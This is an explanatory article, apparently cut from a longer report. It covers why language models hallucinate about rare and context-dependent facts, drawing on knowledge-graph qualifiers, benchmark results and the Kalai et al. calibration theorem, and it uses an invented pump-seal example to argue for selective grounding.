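# Why language models get rare and context-specific relations wrong, and how selective grounding in a knowledge graph can help

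## Common facts, rare facts and facts that hold only in context

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, where each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. It usually answers questions about widely discussed topics correctly. It does worse with facts that few people have written about and facts that hold only at a particular place or time, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

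One remedy is to give the model the missing fact, taken from a document or a database of relations, along with the question. Doing this for every question is wasteful, and an irrelevant document can cause the model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. These problems motivate selective grounding, which means consulting outside evidence only where it is likely to improve the answer.

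### Where a model's facts come from

Most of what a language model can state about the world comes from pretraining, in which developers run the network over trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, books, news and encyclopedias, and adjust its billions of numerical weights so that it predicts each next token a little better. A statement that recurs in many wordings shifts the weights strongly towards completing it correctly, while one that occurs once may have little effect. Parametric knowledge is the usual name for what a model can state from its weights alone, and a closed-book question is one it must answer from that knowledge, without documents, search or a database. The weights keep no record of sources. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can usually trace a search engine's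 error to a faulty page, whereas a model can generate statements that nothing in its training text supports.

Researchers most often test such knowledge with facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Hiding the object turns the triple into a question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) built its test set by sampling triples of sixteen relation types from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, and inserting each subject into a hand-written question for its relation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) took its facts from the prose of Wikipedia articles. Because some of those facts involve several relations at once, it used a looser definition of a fact, as a proposition that links an ordered pair of entities.

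A knowledge graph is a database of triples in which the entities are nodes and the relations are labelled links between them. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), an introduction to the field, adds that the graph is meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world. Software can answer questions that require more than one triple by following the links, for example from the computer scientist Manuel Blum to Caracas and from Caracas to Venezuela.

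A triple alone cannot record the circumstances in which a fact holds, so Wikidata lets contributors add qualifiers, such as a date or a place. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) represents a qualified statement as (s, p, v)[q₁: v₁, …, qₙ: vₙ], where s is the subject, p the property, v its value, and each qᵢ a qualifier with value vᵢ. For example, the actor George C. Scott's marriage becomes (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst)[start time: 1960, end time: 1965]. At the start of 2025, about 332 million of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements, roughly one in five, had at least one qualifier. Some qualifiers only add detail, but others restrict the claim. IBM's German web address, for instance, is the company's official website only for Germany, so copying that triple without its qualifier changes the claim.

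In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component retrieves documents or database entries that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The answer is grounded if it is based on that evidence and a reader can check it there.

### An invented pump

Consider a manufacturer called Harrow and its P40 pump. Both are invented, as are the seal maker and the plant below.

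| Sort of fact | In words | As a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Seawater corrodes carbon steel. | (seawater, corrodes, carbon steel) |
| Rare | A small firm, Ostrell Seals, makes the seal in the P40. | (P40 seal, manufacturer, Ostrell Seals) |
| Usual case | The P40 takes a nitrile seal. | (P40, seal material, nitrile) |
| Context-specific | At the Leith plant the P40 has needed a fluorocarbon seal since March 2026. | (P40, seal material, fluorocarbon)[location: Leith plant, start time: March 2026] |

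Engineering texts often repeat the fact about seawater, but the name of the seal maker might appear in a single parts catalogue. Any dealer's page would mention nitrile, a cheap synthetic rubber. The Leith exception might exist only in the plant's maintenance log. Fluorocarbon rubber tolerates more heat, so a plant that starts to pump a hotter liquid could well have to switch to it. If a database drops the qualifiers, it will hold two triples with different seal materials for the same pump and no way to tell which one applies.

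### Two senses of hallucination

A language model's confident mistake is popularly called a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response", and Kalai and colleagues also use the term for plausible falsehoods. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the earlier research use from machine translation, where the term described output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarisation, where a summary counted as a hallucination if any part of it lacked support in the document, even if that part was true. Both meanings are still in use. A hallucination is therefore a plausible, confidently stated output that is either false about the world or unsupported by the evidence supplied, and writers need to specify which they mean.

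An answer can be supported by the evidence in the prompt and still be false. Suppose an engineer asks which seal the P40 at Leith needs, and the search component supplies a 2024 data sheet that lists nitrile, but the correct seal is fluorocarbon. A grader who checks answers against the data sheet will pass "nitrile", while one who checks against the facts will pass "fluorocarbon", which nothing in the prompt supports.

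To settle such disputes, Liu and colleagues would require every test to specify a reference world W, which fixes what is true, and a conflict policy P, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. For an input x, a truth function then labels each claim c in the output as true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is labelled false. "Nitrile" is a hallucination if the plant's log overrides other sources, but not if the manufacturer's manual is the only source. This definition is useful but narrower than the old summarisation sense, because a claim that the reference does not cover is labelled unknown and does not count as a hallucination. This matters for knowledge graphs, which have many gaps.

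Other papers separate hallucination from factual error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and calls falsity about the world a failure of factuality. The distinction is practical because a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when unsure, without learning anything, whereas extra knowledge makes more of its answers true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction. This definition of hallucination is hard to test because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia and test against that. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts even a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports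 it, reasoning that the model was merely lucky.

Much of this literature sorts hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but papers define "extrinsic" differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses it for output that adds something the source does not contain, such as a true remark about when Jane Austen finished a manuscript. Bang and colleagues use it for output that is inconsistent with the training data. Because the definitions differ, describing an error plainly is safer than using the label.

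Test scores also suggest that staying within a document and recalling facts are separate abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's long answers stayed within a supplied document and, separately, how often it answered closed-book questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the document test and 30.6% on the closed-book test, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and 76.4%. The tests differ in difficulty, and plain accuracy counts declined answers as wrong, so the 30.6% doesn't show how often Claude hallucinated. Still, the gap between the two models was about seven points on the document test and more than forty-five on the closed-book test.

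### Four kinds of underexplored relation

People who call a relation "underexplored" usually mean that it is rare in text and so belongs to the long tail, the very many facts that each appear only a few times. *RPDR* (2026) defines a long-tail question as one whose subject's frequency falls below a threshold. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) regard low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and divide the tail by subject matter into linguistic, cultural, specialised and temporal knowledge. For repairing errors, it is more useful to divide by what the model lacks, which gives four kinds.

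The entity itself may be rare. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024), Maekawa, Iso and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, where the novelist Ellen Litman studied. It answered Stanford, but she went to the University of Pittsburgh. When the training text contains little about an entity, the model may answer with something typical or with a fact about a better-known related entity. Harrow's P40 would be such an entity.

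A well-known entity can have a relation that is rarely discussed. Maekawa and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia mentions a subject, and how often it mentions that subject together with a given relation. George H. W. Bush is near the 90th percentile for mentions as a subject, but the pairing of Bush with his education is only near the 42nd. His name is familiar, but any of the many other facts about him can supply a plausible wrong answer. Search can also retrieve the wrong fact. GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale from its weights, but changed its answer to Texas A&M after the search component supplied a passage about the Bush presidential library there. When the subject was common and the relation rare, search found a passage containing the answer less than 60% of the time, while the larger models did about as well or better from memory. A rare relation of a famous entity may therefore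 be harder for the search component than for a large model.

Other relations are true only under a condition. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) define a question as context-dependent if it has different answers in two contexts, such as two dates. For example, the answer to "Who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. They estimate that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard collection of questions that people typed into Google, are context-dependent. The facts involved need not be rare. Sportswriters have mentioned both players constantly, and a model may well have both answers in its weights. It fails because the question omits the condition, or because the model gives the usual answer despite the condition. Frequency alone therefore doesn't fully explain the problem. Often, though, a relation is both rare and conditional.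 Badhe and colleagues report that models that do well on bar examination questions frequently hallucinate about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

The fourth kind of fact was never in the training text, either because it is private or because it is newer than the training data. Badhe and colleagues call the newer facts the "New Tail". Better prompting cannot recover a fact that the weights do not contain, though a model may sometimes infer the answer from other information, such as inferring that the material is probably fluorocarbon because the liquid is hot. If it cannot, the right closed-book response is to abstain by saying that it does not know. Since outsiders cannot be sure what a given model has never seen, Bang and colleagues test for abstention by asking models about things that do not exist. Any real model asked about the P40 today is in the same position.

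The Leith seal belongs to two of these kinds, since the relation is conditional and the log is private. Adding the log entry to the prompt and asking again tests whether the model answered wrongly because it lacked the fact. If the answer changes from nitrile to fluorocarbon, the model lacked the fact, but if it is still nitrile, the error has another cause.

### Three hard cases

Whether a fact counts as rare can depend on the direction of the question. The hymn writer Charles Wesley is better known than his mother Susanna, so a question asking for Charles's mother has a more common subject than one asking for Susanna's sons. A threshold on the subject's frequency, as in *RPDR*, could therefore class only the second question as long-tail, although both concern the same fact. Counting subject and relation together is better but still covers only one direction. The direction should also be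 recorded, because Calderon and colleagues found that models do worse on questions that reverse the order in which the source text names the two entities, even though they recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice list just as often. Models can still get a relation wrong when they are given text that states it. Maekawa and colleagues gave a small model, Flan-T5-small, a passage that describes Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Mary White and the mother of Charles, and asked for Charles's mother. The model answered Mary White, which is false and unsupported by the passage.

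Popular misconceptions appear often in training text. One example is "Stainless steel doesn't rust", although many grades of stainless steel corrode in seawater. A model that repeats the sentence without qualification is hallucinating if the term means stating a falsehood about the world, but not under Bang and colleagues' definition, because training text supports the sentence. The saying is nearly true in a kitchen, so the misconception is a conditional relation stated without its condition. A graph could supply the condition, but the new entry would have to compete with a very familiar sentence, which is a different task from filling a gap. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the training stages after pretraining reduce common misconceptions.

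The last case is a rule that changed recently. Suppose that the Leith plant used to inspect its seals every six months and moved to every three in November 2026. A model with older training data will answer six, even if it saw the plant's rules. That answer is now false, but Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, just as they do not fault a model with data up to September 2023 for naming Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. With qualifiers that give the old rule an end date and the new rule a start date, both statements stay true, and the error is using an expired statement to answer a question about the present. If the new rule is in the prompt and the model still answers six, the answer is unsupported by the evidence as well as false. This does happen. When Zhang and Choi gave the retrieval systems of 2021 an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, accuracy was still about 15 percentage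 points lower on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had not.

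## How accuracy falls as facts get rarer

Language models answer fewer questions correctly as the facts get rarer. Researchers measured the decline most closely on models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models have learned many facts that those missed. Most of these studies count false answers as errors, but one recent test, HalluHard, counts claims that their cited sources do not support.

### Counting documents

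Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often a fact appeared in a model's pretraining text. They worked mainly with models whose training text was public. A plain text search would have missed much of the evidence because a fact can be worded in many ways, so they used an entity linker, a program that matches each mention of a person, place or thing to its entry in a knowledge graph. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. This method relies on an earlier finding that text mentioning both the subject and object of a triple often states the relation too. They discarded questions with a count of zero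 as probable linking errors, so the study does not cover facts absent from the training text.

The models answered the questions closed-book, with four worked examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. The pattern was similar for GPT-Neo, a second family of models, and for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Accuracy also rose with model size. For questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters.

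A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one document counted as "relevant" to each. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question. Another 27% were useful but insufficient, such as a page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world. The precision of the count is therefore about 60% if partly useful documents are included and 33% if they are not, so only three or four of every ten documents counted as relevant may state the answer.

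Even so, the number of documents mentioning both entities predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either one alone. When the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the fame of the question's subject nor the fame of the answer predicted accuracy. This fits the example of George H. W. Bush's education.

The correlation might arise because questions about rare facts are harder. To check this, the researchers took questions from Natural Questions that five human annotators had answered, and graded one annotator's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend, perhaps because questions about obscure things tend to be simple and their Wikipedia articles short. This shows that the rare questions are not harder to understand. It doesn't show that people could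 answer them from memory, because the annotators had the article in front of them.

As the other check, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions for each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every relevant document from C4, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on rare questions, because the first had already got most of those wrong. The experiment is good evidence that models owe their correct answers about common facts to the documents that mention them, but it supports the claim about rare facts only indirectly. The deletions also removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse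 at everything. Training a third model without a random 30% of the pages would have separated the effect of losing relevant documents from the effect of less training, though a slight general loss is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98), so each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human annotators or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵, which is still over 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B. Both the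 annotators and the trained system had text to consult, which made their accuracy a demanding target for a closed-book model. The researchers also expected little from more data, because making a corpus five times larger usually brought small gains and largely the same facts were rare in all five corpora they studied, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Popular subjects and guessable relations

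Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers can't count the documents in it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* instead used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, a measure that works for any model. Its test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering sixteen relation types. Each type has a fixed question form, so famous and obscure subjects can be compared on the same question. GPT-3 answered 35% of the set correctly from its weights.

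On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo 6B scored 15%, GPT-Neo 20B 16% and GPT-3 davinci-003, a much larger model, 19%. Nearly all the benefit of size came from popular subjects, roughly those with more than 10,000 views a month. Larger models could learn facts about somewhat less popular subjects, but they improved little on the least popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady gain from size. *When Not to Trust Language Models* suggests that earlier work found more benefit from size because its questions were mostly about popular entities.

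Accuracy depends on the type of relation as well as the subject's popularity, because people write about some relations far more than others and some answers are easy to guess. A model with no training data about a village called Nowa Wieś can still infer from the spelling that it is probably in Poland. If a relation has few possible answers, the most common one will often be right, and the models tended to give it, for instance answering "red" when asked for a colour. On PopQA's "country" questions, accuracy was high at every level of popularity, and no model showed a clear trend. But the title of an obscure film seldom hints at its director. On relations such as director, author and occupation, the larger models scored lower overall, and their accuracy depended heavily on the subject's popularity.

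The scores of 15% to 19% therefore probably overstate how much those models had learned about obscure subjects, since they pool all sixteen relations and include lucky guesses. A guess follows the usual pattern, so it tends to succeed on ordinary relations and fail on exceptions. A model that wasn't trained on Harrow's catalogue might guess that the P40 takes a nitrile seal, because many pumps do, but that is wrong at the Leith plant. The model also has no way to guess the name Ostrell Seals.

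PopQA graded answers only as right or wrong. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) told models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence, so that wrong answers could be counted separately from "unsure" ones. They wrote about 18,000 questions and sorted the entities by popularity into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. The tail contains more than 99.9% of the titles in the film database IMDb. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.3% for the head to 33.4% for the torso and 19.0% for the tail.

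| Model and entities | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both gave fewer correct answers about obscure entities than about famous ones, but the number of wrong answers also depended on how often each model declined to answer. GPT-4 declined far more often on obscure entities, so it gave fewer wrong answers about them, even though a larger share of the answers it did give were wrong. Llama 2 declined at nearly the same rate throughout, so its wrong answers rose as the entities became more obscure.

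Sun and colleagues also sorted relations by how many triples in a large knowledge graph use them, and found no consistent effect on accuracy. GPT-4 did somewhat worse on the rarer relations (36.8% against 42.9%), while ChatGPT did somewhat better (22.3% against 18.6%). The researchers suggest that a rare relation usually has a name that a model can understand, and that the facts recorded under it often concern famous entities. Accuracy seems to depend on how often text connects a particular entity with a particular relation or answer.

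### Rare facts in 2026

Those models are all old now, and the current standard test for short questions about obscure facts is *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,000 questions selected from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 that OpenAI published in late 2024. Most of the questions concern niche facts, such as where the biologist David Hibbett took his first degree. The original set had many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and some wrong answers in the key. The researchers removed or corrected these, balanced the topics, and dropped questions that three leading models of the time could all answer. The test has no matching set of common facts, so it measures how many obscure facts a model can state but not how steeply accuracy falls as facts get rarer.

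Without search tools, GPT-4o answered 34.4% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3%. Google DeepMind (2025) later reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same comparison. The gain over GPT-4o partly reflects how the questions were chosen, because GPT-4o was one of the three models used to filter out easy ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were not used for filtering, so the rise between them is a fairer measure of progress.

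These scores mix knowledge with willingness to answer. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%, but Claude attempted only 35.5% of them and GPT-5 attempted 94.6%. Both were right on about 54% of the questions they attempted. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether Claude could have answered more of the others. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI dealt with this problem in August 2026 by adding to every question an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Among the models that Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are better for comparing what models know, although they also reward lucky guesses.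 Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen the test material in training, which is a risk with any public set of questions.

Models still miss many rare facts in closed-book tests. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, another test of recall, at 68%. But Kandpal and colleagues' forecast that good performance on rare facts would take a quadrillion parameters now looks much too pessimistic. Gemini 3 Pro answers more than 70% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly from its weights, and although Google does not publish its size, no known model is close to a quadrillion parameters. The comparison is loose, because nobody can place those questions on their curve without counting the relevant documents for each one. The curve also described a single family of models trained on the same text, whereas developers have since changed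 the data and training methods as well as the size. Size still seems to matter, since Artificial Analysis (2026) observed a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience among models with public weights.

People also ask language models for longer answers, such as explanations of a court case or a medical guideline, which can contain dozens of small facts, many of them obscure. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge fetched the sources, including full PDFs, and marked a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support it. The judge agreed with human annotators on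 whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Averaged over the four subjects, the hallucination rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. With web search, the rates were 30.2% and 38.2%. The rates include true statements with the wrong citation, so they do not measure how much of what the models wrote was false. For programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one invented package, function or argument. Both models date from late 2025.

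Without search, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims about research papers failed because of the reference, while 83.9% failed because the source did not support the content. Fan and colleagues suspect this gap reflects how often each kind of information appears online. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. If so, this is the same dependence on frequency that Kandpal and colleagues measured, though a detailed finding is also harder to state exactly than a title.

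The programming questions give a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 28.7% of its responses about Python, which is very widely used, and in 62.0% of those about the less common Elixir. For DeepSeek-Chat, the rates were 48.7% and 82.7%. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, at 20.0% for Python and 23.3% for Elixir.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to see when models invent an answer and when they abstain. Some asked about real but little-known artworks and papers, such as the dimensions of a painting shown at a local gallery. Others asked about fictitious works in the same wording. The models invented answers more often about the real works and abstained more often about the fictitious ones, possibly because traces of a real work in the training text give a guess some chance of being right. Wrong answers can therefore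 be more frequent when a model has a little information about a subject than when it has none. If Harrow were a real firm with a few dozen mentions online, a model might be more likely to make up an answer about the P40 than it is now.

### Conditions, which the tests mostly leave out

These tests vary how well known an entity is, or collect obscure facts. They vary the conditions under which a relation holds much less, and several deliberately exclude conditional facts. Cheng and colleagues' closed-book test includes only facts that never change or whose date is given in the question. Sun and colleagues removed attributes that change over time, and the original SimpleQA required answers that would stay the same. This is practical because an answer key made of stable facts remains correct for years. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can handle an exception like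 the seal at Leith.

PopQA accepts any object that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation, regardless of qualifiers. If Wikidata held both statements about the P40's seal, PopQA would accept either "nitrile" or "fluorocarbon" as the seal material and miss the error that matters to an engineer at Leith. HalluHard comes somewhat closer to testing for such errors, because some of its legal questions are about changes in the law, but its legal hallucination rate combines these with other questions, including ones from bar exams. SituatedQA varies the date and place, but Zhang and Choi ran it on systems from 2021.

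A test to separate the two causes would need both well-known and obscure entities, with one question about the usual case and one about an exception for each entity. Wikidata's qualified statements could supply some of the material. For example, IBM's general web address is a usual case and its German address is an exception. If models got the exceptions wrong even for companies as famous as IBM, the obscurity of the entity could not be the reason. Exceptions would still tend to appear less often in text, so the researchers would also have to count how often the training text states each fact, and compare pairs with similar counts.

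## Why a model guesses at facts it has hardly seen

Rarity explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it guesses anyway, as DeepSeek-V3 did with its three wrong birthdays. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guesses to two stages of training. Pretraining fits a model to the statistics of text, so a well-fitted model will complete "was born on" with a date whether or not it has learned the right one. Later training could teach it to decline, but on most of the tests developers use to compare models, guessing has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". In this section, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false about the world.

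### From missing facts to false statements

The argument about pretraining concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. A model can learn the rule behind "572 is less than 120,523" and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. In the formal version, each prompt has a set of possible answers, and one is chosen at random to be correct, independently of every other prompt. The theory assumes that every response in the training text is either the correct answer or an abstention. Real text also contains errors, so real models may do worse than the theory predicts.

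The next step compares generating statements with judging them. Imagine a test, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, that mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random false ones. Any language model can take it. The model assigns each statement a probability, so an examiner can count a statement as "valid" if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The share of false statements that the model generates, err, then satisfies

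err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_iiv is the model's error rate on the test, |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. The middle term is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones.

The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The true statements among them receive very little of it, so most goes to false ones.

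Calibration means that a forecaster's probabilities match how often things happen, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The proof needs this match at only one threshold. Pretraining tends to produce it. The usual training loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 40% of the text, but the model gives them a total probability of 30%. Raising all their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, so the loss is not yet at a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope under this rescaling, and the slope is zero at a minimum. They also reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is less so. Those plots cover only multiple-choice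 questions, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* distinguishes calibration on such questions from calibration over the facts a model generates.

If people's birthdays never appear in the training data, the model cannot tell the true dates from false ones, so its error rate on Is-It-Valid is one half. Doubling that gives one, so nearly every birthday a calibrated model gives for these people is wrong, except for the 1 in 365 it gets right by chance.

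*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how often such people appear, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next example will be new is the share of examples so far that have appeared exactly once. If we remove one example from the data and treat it as the next one, it is new exactly when it was a singleton, meaning a fact that occurs only once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices concern people whom no other notice mentions, about a fifth of future notices will concern new people.

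The unavoidable errors in this proof therefore fall on facts that never appear in the training data, and the singletons only indicate how common those facts are. Under the proof, a model can still memorise a fact it has seen once, such as a catalogue entry that names Ostrell Seals. Models often fail to memorise such facts, but that is a finding about how they learn, and Kandpal and colleagues' document counts are better evidence for it than this proof.

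### The bound and the birthday case

For arbitrary facts, the steps combine into Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the probability that the model's response is false, with each prompt weighted by how often it comes up.
- N is the number of training examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a response.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
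- E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N.
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold, here 1/min|E_c|, and the share of the training distribution that those responses make up.

The inequality holds with at least 99% probability over the random choice of correct answers and training examples. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, gives the same result as Theorem 3.

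With birthdays in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. Let the singleton rate be 0.20.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | none, because the result is negative |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |

Even with perfect calibration, the bound is above zero only for collections of more than about 330,000 examples, so it gives no information about smaller ones. At a million examples, the minimum error rate it guarantees is less than half of the 20% that the singleton rate suggests. The bound is this weak because of the proof's allowance for sampling error. The same theorem describes a calibrated procedure that memorises every answer in the data and otherwise picks a date at random, abstaining only as often as the text does. Its error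 rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, which is 0.21 at a million examples and 0.20 at 100 million. For large N, this upper bound and the lower bound are nearly equal, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can reach.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model (one with pretraining only) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That wording leaves unclear whether the percentages are shares of people or of training examples. Suppose the data mention 100 people, 20 of them once and the other 80 ten times each. A fifth of the people are singletons, but there are 820 examples, so the singleton rate sr is 20/820, or 2.4%. The error rate is also weighted by frequency, so it can be low overall even when the model answers very poorly about obscure people, because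 few prompts in the training distribution concern them. An engineer who asks only about obscure pumps will see a much higher error rate than the average.

The 2023 bound has the same form, but it doesn't cover prompts or abstentions, and it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that ratio is 1/364, so the bound subtracts 0.82 and gives no information about them. It suits statements that have far more false versions than true ones, such as who ate which sandwich, where, when and why. The 2025 bound improves on it by covering cases as simple as birthdays.

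### Where the premises fail

Most relations are less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that can guess a village's country from its name does better than chance on facts it has never seen, so the theorem no longer determines its error rate. The 2023 paper allows a little dependence between facts (for example, nobody can eat lunch in a thousand places on one day), but it requires that no unseen fact be very likely. The 2025 theorem requires full independence, and its bound is weak for relations with few possible answers. If the P40's seal could be any of five rubbers, there are four wrong answers and the second term of the bound is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate when the singleton rate is below 0.5.

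The seal maker's name, which cannot be guessed, comes closest of the facts about the P40 to meeting the theorem's conditions. The Leith exception does not meet them, because the usual pattern points to a wrong answer.

Models also hallucinate about facts that are not rare. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is about zero, and, as expected, models rarely get them wrong. But chatbots have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications appear in several places, such as the author's web page, an index and other papers' bibliographies. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* concludes that pretraining statistics do not force these errors and that limited model capacity may be the cause. If so, consulting a database would help even if every entry came from the model's own training data, and grounding would be useful for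 facts common enough to learn as well as for missing ones.

The theorem applies to calibrated models. A model can in principle avoid hallucination by giving up calibration, but it then fits the training text less well. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If a model abstains on every prompt but its training text contains no abstentions, abstention has a probability of 1 under the model and 0 in the text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. Adding more statements of ignorance to the training text is only a partial remedy, because a calibrated model abstains no more often than such statements occur in the text.

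Collecting more text may not remove singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that in collections with many rare items and a few very common ones, the share that appears exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicate pages before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

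### An experiment with controlled repetition

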